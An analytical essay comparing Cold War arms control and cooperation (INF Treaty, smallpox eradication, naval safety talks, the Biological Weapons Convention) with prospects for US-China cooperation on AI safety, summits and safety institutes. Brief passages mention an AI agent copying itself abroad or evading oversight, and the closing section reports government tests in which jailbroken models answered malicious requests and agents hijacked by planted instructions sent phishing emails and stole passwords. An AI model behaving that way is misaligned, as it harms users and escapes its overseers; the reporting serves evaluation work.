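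On 26 February 1987, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, agreed to separate the medium-range missiles from the rest. Gorbachev announced the change two days later, and the United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March. In April, Gorbachev made further concessions, agreeing to include shorter-range missiles. These included the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet Union had tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500.

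Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev and his foreign minister got the Oka missile into the deal by keeping the chief of the General Staff out of the room. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". It was smaller than it looked, because the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, which only a few senior officers knew. Then in May a West German amateur pilot flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister.

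Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all of the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. These were only 3 or 4 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and both countries could keep the warheads. The inspections were more novel than the cuts. Inspectors watched the destruction and continuously monitored a former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, according to the encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty*. Soviet officials had accepted more intrusion than the Americans expected and offered to go further. A rival that agrees to limits may therefore also agree to inspection, though an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile.

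### Did the missiles produce the treaty?

The order of events supports the case for negotiating from strength. Soviet leaders rejected the zero option while it was uncertain whether NATO would deploy its missiles, and accepted a broader version four years after NATO went ahead. Historians including Hal Brands, William Inboden and John Gaddis credit Reagan with a deliberate strategy, set out in 1982 and 1983 directives, to build up strength, contain Soviet expansion and negotiate. Edwards (2020), in *How Ronald Reagan Won the Cold War*, goes further and says that Reagan had his advisers draw up a plan to win.

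While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev called the Pershings "a gun pressed to our temple". Notes of the February 1987 Politburo meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), show Gorbachev arguing that Western Europe would not agree to remove the Pershings unless the Soviet Union made large cuts of its own. He evidently wanted the Pershings removed and expected to make concessions in return.

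The historian Melvyn Leffler doubts that American strength mattered much. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), he argues that Reagan contributed more by wanting to abolish nuclear weapons and by winning Gorbachev's trust. Gorbachev's closest aide, Anatoly Chernyaev, said that American rhetoric and rearmament had perhaps "played no role whatsoever" in Soviet decisions. Other former officials called SDI a fantasy, and Gorbachev said in 1999 that they had not been afraid of it.

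These recollections are weaker evidence than they sound. Leffler concedes that many other Soviet officials remembered SDI as decisive, and people who gave way under pressure have a motive to deny it later. Most of the testimony is also about SDI or the American build-up as a whole, which could have been irrelevant even if the missiles in West Germany mattered. The Politburo notes also fit poorly with what Gorbachev said in 1999. In the notes, when a colleague asked what the Soviets would lose by taking the SS-20s out of the package, Gorbachev answered that they needed the SS-20s to delay SDI.

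Savranskaya and Blanton make a better argument against the strength explanation by showing that the Soviet side had its own reasons to disarm. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the General Staff's studies had found that troops crossing a radioactive battlefield could not manage even 50, and that most of them would die. A nuclear war would therefore cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, while removing nuclear weapons from Europe would preserve it. The General Staff, not Gorbachev's reformers, drafted the 1986 abolition plan. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race partly because he thought it was ruining the economy.

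Reagan's political weakness also played a part. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum favouring a separate treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), his main argument was that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that the Soviet Union would get no agreement before Reagan left office unless it made a major new offer. Politburo members also wanted to offset the bad publicity from resuming nuclear tests that same week.

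The evidence suggests that the deployment was probably necessary for a treaty on these terms but far from sufficient. Without the Pershings, the Soviet Union would have had much less to gain by giving up its SS-20s. But the missiles had been arriving for sixteen months when Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had responded by leaving the talks and deploying more of their own. The decisive change was a new leader who saw Soviet interests differently. A coalition can't arrange for such a leader to take power, but it can have an offer ready when one does.

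Strength also hindered a larger agreement. At Reykjavik the two leaders had discussed halving their long-range weapons, but Reagan would not accept limits on SDI in exchange. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he blamed the Soviets for making everything conditional on ending the programme. The superpowers did not sign a treaty with deep cuts in long-range weapons until 1991. Still, the defenders' case depends on a real sacrifice by the side applying the pressure, and the United States did give up 846 missiles, including every Pershing II.

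According to Gassert and colleagues, Soviet leaders had underestimated NATO's ability to unite, which supports the claim that cohesion creates leverage. But some NATO allies disliked the deal once it came within reach. Margaret Thatcher and Kohl feared that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe exposed to the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. Thatcher accepted the deal in May 1987, once it was clear that Reagan was determined. In August, Kohl agreed to scrap 72 older West German missiles that the Soviets wanted included, under pressure from abroad and from an overwhelmingly anti-nuclear public at home. The protests that had threatened NATO's resolve in 1983 had helped to shape that public opinion.

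### Agreements at other balances of power

Strength did not produce agreement in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. It would not open its territory to inspection while the United States kept a monopoly, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

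In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American strength might help explain the agreement, since the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. So might the Cuban missile crisis ten months earlier, which had frightened both governments enough that they also set up a hotline. The ban was modest. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would permit, and it left Soviet leaders free to keep closing the gap in weapons.

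By 1972 the superpowers were nearly equal in long-range weapons. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites. The ABM Treaty was based on the idea that neither country would attack if it was sure to be destroyed in return, so a defence that protected one of them would make both less safe. Each side could use its own satellites to check that the other was keeping to the limits. Those who favour negotiating from strength can point out that the United States had already begun building missile defences and so had something to trade.

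| | Nuclear balance | Recent crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | None comparable to Cuba | No agreement |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Large American lead | Cuba, ten months earlier | Agreement, but testing continued underground |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | None comparable to Cuba | Limits on launchers and missile defences |
| First INF talks, 1981–83 | Parity overall, Soviet lead in missiles based in Europe | Able Archer, in the last month | Soviet walkout |
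| INF Treaty, 1987 | Parity overall, both sides with new missiles in Europe | Able Archer, four years earlier | 2,692 missiles destroyed |

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially famous ones. But superiority predicts agreement poorly in these cases, since the greatest American advantage produced no agreement and the next greatest produced a partial ban. Fear better explains 1963, when both sides were afraid at once and reached an agreement within a year. It can't explain 1972, though, and after Able Archer the Soviets stayed away from the talks for another sixteen months. Parity has the best record of the three, although the talks of 1981 to 1983 failed despite it. The superpowers were roughly equal overall each time they agreed to limit the weapons themselves. Both times, each side also had something the other wanted to restrict, and neither had to accept permanent inferiority.

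NATO sought strength to catch up with the Soviet Union. In its 1979 communiqué, it described a Soviet lead in missiles aimed at Europe and asked for equal limits. According to Jack Matlock, the National Security Council's Soviet specialist, whom Leffler quotes, senior American officials, including the secretaries of state and defence, agreed at a private breakfast in November 1983 that they should not seek military superiority or try to bring down the Soviet system. Other officials had more ambitious aims, but the 1987 treaty left both countries with none of the missiles it covered.

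The coalition that Amodei and Anthropic propose would instead widen an existing lead, and China would have to change how it governs itself before it could join. That makes the plan look more like 1946 than 1979. Boot (2024), in *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war*, warns that myths about Reagan's pressure on the Soviet Union are encouraging mistaken policies towards China. The 1979 precedent could still help the coalition's defenders if they also copied the offer to trade away the missiles. NATO specified which missiles it would deploy, and Reagan later specified which Soviet missiles would have to be removed for the deployment to be cancelled. An equivalent offer would state which chip controls the coalition would lift and which verifiable limits on AI it wanted in return.

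### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. Its inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a new medium-range missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The United States gave Russia's violation as the official reason, but China was also a factor. China had never been a party to the treaty and was free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up, so both countries had come to see the ban as a handicap.

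NATO's members formally backed the American accusation, though not wholeheartedly. The secretary general would only call a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment", and the German foreign minister regretted the withdrawal. The episode gives little support to the defenders' second claim, that a cohesive coalition makes an agreement enforceable. In the five years after the public accusation, the allies found no penalty that brought Russia back into compliance, and the American withdrawal left both countries free to build the missiles again.

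## Smallpox, nuclear accidents and other dangers the Cold War blocs faced together

The INF Treaty came after eight years of pressure and bargaining over missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on several other dangers without either side first gaining an advantage. These projects are a good test of the critics' claim that blocs prevent joint work on shared dangers, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact were armed alliances that planned for war with each other.

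### The Soviet proposal to end smallpox

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form. Soviet health officials had stopped it from spreading at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but it kept coming back from Afghanistan and Iran, and they recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. In May 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to eradicate the disease everywhere. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, Zhdanov reasoned that countries without smallpox were spending large sums on vaccination to keep it out and would have to continue until someone removed the source. He thought eradication would take ten years. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried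 vaccine, which keeps in hot climates.

The Soviet Union and its allies left the WHO in 1948, complaining that Eastern Europe received too little help. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the WHO replied that its constitution had no provision for leaving and kept counting them as members. Soviet officials could therefore return ten years later without asking their rivals to admit them.

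American officials were unenthusiastic about the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. Their government was paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role, and Manela describes the proposal as an attempt to take the initiative in international health. The World Health Assembly voted unanimously for eradication in 1959 but provided almost no money. The WHO's director-general estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would cost $97.7 million, while the smallpox budget for 1960 was about $190,000.

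Rivalry only partly explains this slow start. In 1955, when the Soviet Union was still absent, the same assembly had rejected eradication as unrealistic, and many scientists continued to doubt that eradicating a disease was possible. Still, smallpox was killing up to two million people a year as late as 1967, so a great many people would have died from even a short delay caused by rivalry.

The American position changed in 1965. Mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, the malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States believed in international cooperation, and on 18 May he promised to help end smallpox by 1975. Officials argued differently at home, where one called disease and poverty the "best breeding place for Communism". The Cold War had delayed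 the programme for several years, but it now gave the United States a reason to help fund it.

### American money and Soviet vaccine

The WHO began its intensified smallpox programme in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Soviet officials at first objected to an American leading it, since the idea had been theirs. But the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, later told Henderson they had "checked you out" and would give their full support. Henderson made a point of crediting the Soviet Union for the idea and dealt with faulty Soviet vaccine privately. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field.

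The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine that Manela says the campaign used. The United States gave more than 190 million, mostly to western and central Africa. Manela's total appears to cover only donated vaccine, since laboratories in the affected regions were making about 250 million doses a year by 1971, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history.

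The official accounts for 1967 to 1979 show a much larger contribution from the United States, at $25 million, than from the Soviet Union, at $8.8 million, or Sweden, at $15.7 million. But donors set the value of their own vaccine, which averaged $17 per thousand doses, while production in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40. At that cost, all the doses the Soviet Union had donated since 1958 would have been worth $51 million to $68 million. Foreign help totalled $98 million, and the affected countries spent about $200 million of their own.

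The smallpox eradication campaign began with a plan to vaccinate almost everyone. When that proved impractical, health workers concentrated on finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people around them. The campaign continued through civil wars in Nigeria and Bangladesh, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, according to the Center for Global Development's *How do we know*.

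Countries could save money only by stopping vaccination, and to do that they had to believe that smallpox was gone everywhere else. Some governments had hidden cases, so from 1973 the WHO sent 22 commissions of independent scientists, including some of the strongest sceptics, to check 63 countries. Indonesia let the commission that visited in 1974 go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries did the same.

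The people of the affected countries gained the most from eradication, but both superpowers also benefited. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, and *Lessons and Benefits* cites an estimate that it has since saved the equivalent of its entire contribution to the eradication campaign every 26 days. The Soviet Union no longer had to worry about infected travellers from the south.

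Self-interest alone can't explain why the two sides worked together so well, since both had the same interest in 1959. Manela points out that political leaders approved the programme and then largely ignored it, leaving the work to health officials, who agreed about science even when their governments agreed about little else. The WHO also gave them a neutral place to work and took the credit, which neither superpower would have wanted to give to the other. Henderson recalled just one Cold War quarrel, when a Soviet co-author kept a quotation from the dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn out of the final report, but Manela suspects relations were more fragile than that.

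### Avoiding a war by accident

Most of the smallpox campaign coincided with the improvement in relations known as détente, so it doesn't show that cooperation can survive when blocs are at their most hostile. The superpowers' efforts to avoid an accidental nuclear war provide a harder test.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. To save time, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer to remove the missiles read on the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a pair of teleprinters connected by cable. They encrypted messages with commercially available machines and random key tapes, so neither side had to reveal its own encryption methods. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American planes were flying to help a damaged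 American ship, not to join the fighting. The hotline benefited both countries without requiring either to give away anything that would have helped the other in a war.

The American and Soviet navies created danger at sea by flying planes close to one another and by bumping and threatening each other's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements from the summit, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that the arms control treaties overshadowed it.

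The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Each navy therefore had to share something about how it operated, though not about its submarines. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines.

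The two navies agreed to meet every year to discuss violations. The arrangement came under strain in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the meeting existed to deal with violations, and the Americans went to Moscow two weeks later. They refused the usual lavish entertainment there, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

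The meetings continued every year through 1983, the year of Able Archer and the Soviet walkout from the missile talks. John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in calling his own navy's agreement a success, and Winkler gives no count of incidents before and after 1972. But he also served in the Reagan administration, which had few reasons to praise Soviet conduct. The meetings are the best Cold War evidence that practical safety work can continue while relations between blocs are very bad.

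The United States also told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that American officials shared the basic designs in the early 1960s. They could share them because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States stood to gain as much as the Soviet Union, since a rogue Soviet officer would probably have fired at an American target.

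The disclosure's effect is less clear. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from launching weapons without orders and might have developed locks anyway. Locks can also have military value, because a government that trusts them can keep more weapons ready to fire. Sharing also becomes harder as the technology improves. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding compared American attempts at nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

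### Writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty together

In August 1967, American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. By January 1968 they had filled it in, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature that July. The two governments worked together to draft the treaty and persuade other countries to sign it. They did not have to share weapons technology, and both kept their arsenals.

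The Western alliance was at first an obstacle to a nuclear nonproliferation treaty. In the early 1960s, the United States wanted to create a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with West Germans among the crews. Soviet leaders, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, refused any treaty that would allow it. Agreement became possible after President Johnson let the plan drop and the Soviet side stopped objecting to American warheads already in allied countries under American control.

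The alliance also made the treaty easier for West Germany to accept. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, which gave it less reason to want its own bomb. This supports defenders of blocs, who could argue that an AI coalition would make restraint easier by reassuring its members in the same way. But the United States had to disappoint West Germany to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union, and West German politicians resented the result. A coalition that always put its members' wishes first would have found this agreement much harder to make.

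*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the NPT's relative success with the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT preserved the dominance of both superpowers, which made it acceptable to the Soviets, but India refused to sign because the terms were unequal. Other countries could object to an AI agreement between the United States and China for the same reason.

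### The secret biological weapons programme

The superpowers also submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

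The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but neither it nor its allies could prove what had happened or make the Soviet Union stop. Vaccine research also uses much of the same equipment and knowledge as weapons research, so even an inspector inside a Biopreparat laboratory might have been unsure what its scientists were doing.

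The Soviet biological weapons programme makes smallpox eradication a much less comforting example of cooperation. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that the Soviet military had kept tons of smallpox virus as a weapon. Other evidence does not confirm every detail of his account. If he is right about the smallpox, the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate a disease while preparing to spread it. Eradication would also have made the weapon more dangerous, because people in other countries stopped getting vaccinated.

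Alibek also said he had believed that the United States was hiding a programme of its own until he visited American sites in December 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet scientists could not confirm this themselves. If their superiors believed the same thing, the breach was partly a security dilemma that inspections could have eased. If Soviet leaders simply wanted the weapons, inspections would at least have made them harder to hide.

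This case supports the argument for an AI coalition, because it shows that a government can fully understand a danger, sign an agreement about it, and then ignore the agreement. But it doesn't show that a coalition would have done better, since NATO existed throughout and its members had no more success enforcing the convention than they later had with the INF Treaty.

### Which conditions AI safety meets

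The United States and the Soviet Union both feared disease and accidental war, but shared fear was not enough to produce cooperation. The officials who ran Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, had the same fears. The more successful joint projects had at least two other advantages. The help did little to strengthen the rival's forces, and in most cases each side could check for itself whether the other was keeping its promises.

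| | Did the help strengthen the rival's forces? | Could each side check on the other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Very little | Yes, by counting doses and cases | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Hotline, 1963 | No | Yes, by testing the line | In use by 1967 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Yes, crews saw violations | Both navies changed some practices |
| Weapon locks, early 1960s | Perhaps slightly | No | Effect on Soviet weapons unclear |
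| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No | Partly, through inspections of states without the bomb | Both superpowers kept their weapons, and most other states gave up the option |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Defensive research could serve weapons work | No | Large secret Soviet programme |

Warnings about AI accidents meet these conditions best. If an AI agent copied itself from California to servers in China, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts what to look for without explaining how to build the agent. The hotline and the yearly naval meetings are useful models for such warnings. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the weapon locks, suggesting that incident reporting and risk-management procedures are safer subjects than technical work. Verification is another candidate, according to Bucknall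 and colleagues. A warning still depends on someone being willing to admit a mistake, and the Soviet government instead blamed the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat.

Work on making models safer is harder to share. NATO countries kept military technology from the Soviet Union but had no reason to restrict smallpox vaccine, whereas an AI bloc would restrict the same technology that creates the danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method can make a model safer but also more useful, so a government that shared an improved version could help its rival catch up. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon pose a different problem, since they may reveal secret information about such weapons.

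AI safety also lacks the political obscurity that helped the smallpox officials. The American and Chinese presidents have discussed it at their meetings since 2023, so scientists are unlikely to get the freedom that Henderson and Venediktov had.

Even nuclear security, which meets the conditions better, has suffered from the current rivalry. In 2016, China and the United States opened a centre near Beijing for joint work on protecting nuclear materials. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". Critics of blocs need to show specific losses like this one, but NTI blames the rivalry in general, not any alliance or export rule. Experts from both countries still met at the centre for two days in July 2026, although official talks between their governments had not resumed.

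## China inside the AI safety summits and outside the network of safety institutes

China has a place in only one of two important forums on AI safety. It has taken part in the international AI summits since 2023, but the institutes that test AI models left it out when they formed a network in November 2024. Keeping a country in a forum can make later cooperation possible. For example, the Soviet Union could propose eradicating smallpox in 1958 because the WHO had kept counting it as a member through years of absence. Many of the same governments belong to both AI forums, so comparing the two gives some idea of what including or excluding China achieves. The comparison is rough because a new American president who cared much less about AI safety took office two months after the network's launch.

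### What the four summits asked of governments

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite controversy. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to identify shared risks, write their own policies and support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration did not require any government to restrict companies.

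On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met leaders of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and agreed that new models should be tested before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to share results, where this was safe, with other countries where a model would be in use. They would work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The group included neither China nor any Chinese company, so China had no part in the testing plans from the start, even though it had signed the summit's declaration.

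At the second summit, in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. A model might cross one if it could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, or evade human oversight by copying itself. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but China did not sign, as Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), British officials welcomed China's participation but did not explain why it had not signed.

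The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains none. It mostly covers access to AI, jobs and energy use, and its one short paragraph on safety praises the earlier summits. China signed it along with about 60 other countries and organisations, but the United States and Britain refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government said the text lacked practical clarity and avoided harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS. DW reported that Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that buying cheap technology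 from authoritarian countries meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the eventual number of endorsing countries and organisations at 91. The declaration was easy to endorse because it included no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah noted in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit itself. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led AI bloc, at the summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

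| Agreement | Who joined | China | United States | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Identify shared risks and write national policies |
| Bletchley testing session, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the group | Joined | Test models before and after release |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Develop thresholds for severe risks |
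| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Signed | Refused | Broad aims on access, jobs and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Nothing concrete |

More governments signed the summit statements as the texts became less demanding. China doesn't seem to have caused this change, though a defender of blocs could take it as a warning about inviting rivals. China did not join the Seoul statement, which the other governments adopted anyway. The later summits had hosts with different priorities, and the American government had lost interest in AI safety. Still, inviting China to a meeting was not enough to get it to sign a demanding text.

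The summits also produced the *International AI Safety Report*, which involved more substantive work than the declarations. Every country at Bletchley agreed to support it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). For the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, helped to write the report. This cooperation counts against the claim that rivalry prevents joint work. But the report reviews evidence without giving either side access to the other's models, so, like the smallpox campaign, it does little to strengthen a rival.

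### A network of "key partners"

The plan for a network of safety institutes came from the leaders' meeting in Seoul. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), the ten countries and the EU said they wanted a network "among key partners". Its members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, create tests together, and monitor accidents and other harms. They would also promote "appropriate research security practices", which suggests they were already thinking about leaks.

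The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya's membership means that the network has never consisted only of rich American allies.

China had no national safety institute in November 2024, but this does not fully explain its absence from the network. The network also admitted "government mandated offices", and China had several candidates. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) identified government-linked Chinese institutions that were already doing similar work to the American and British institutes. China announced an official counterpart in February 2025, after which the lack of an institute could no longer explain its absence.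 In July 2026, the network still had the same ten members.

China's part in the network's joint testing exercises was still uncertain in early 2025, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The network's bigger problem that year was the United States, its first chair. The American institute's founding director resigned soon after the change of president, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI. The network had also expected $3.8 million in American funding through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled.

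In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government) described the new focus as the science of measuring what AI can do. Measuring capabilities well can still help with safety, but the members removed that shared purpose from the network's name.

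The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. The British institute summarised it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026). The guidance, written for outside organisations that test models, covers choosing a benchmark, keeping logs, getting a model to perform at its best and making scores comparable. These details can change a result. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose. Two honest institutes could easily disagree about a model because one left out the prompt.

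### How China built a counterpart

Chinese interest in a safety institute grew out of the summits. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of scientists and former officials who had worried about catastrophic risk for years. The institutes that the British and American governments announced at Bletchley gave them a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the idea. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant.

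Several groups then competed for the role, setting up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and creating websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The government avoided choosing between them. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. People connected with it include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

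In 2025, CnAISDA could do little beyond representing China abroad and advising the government. It did not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called CnAISDA an "all-star team, with limited resources". Some of its members do test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

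CnAISDA bears little resemblance, apart from its timing, to the rival institution that critics of blocs predict excluded states will build. Its founders began planning it before the network existed, called it China's version of a safety institute, and gave it a website that seems to be only in English. At the launch they circulated a proposal for a system centred on the United Nations, in which safety institutes around the world would discuss common risks and share good practice. People who wanted a rival to the network would be unlikely to have designed an institution that the network could so easily admit. The Chinese government's motives may be different, and Singer and colleagues think it supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The name also varies with the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

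### Testing a rival's models

Although China is outside the network, the American institute, CAISI, has tested Chinese models. In September 2025, it published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from American companies. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its own refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

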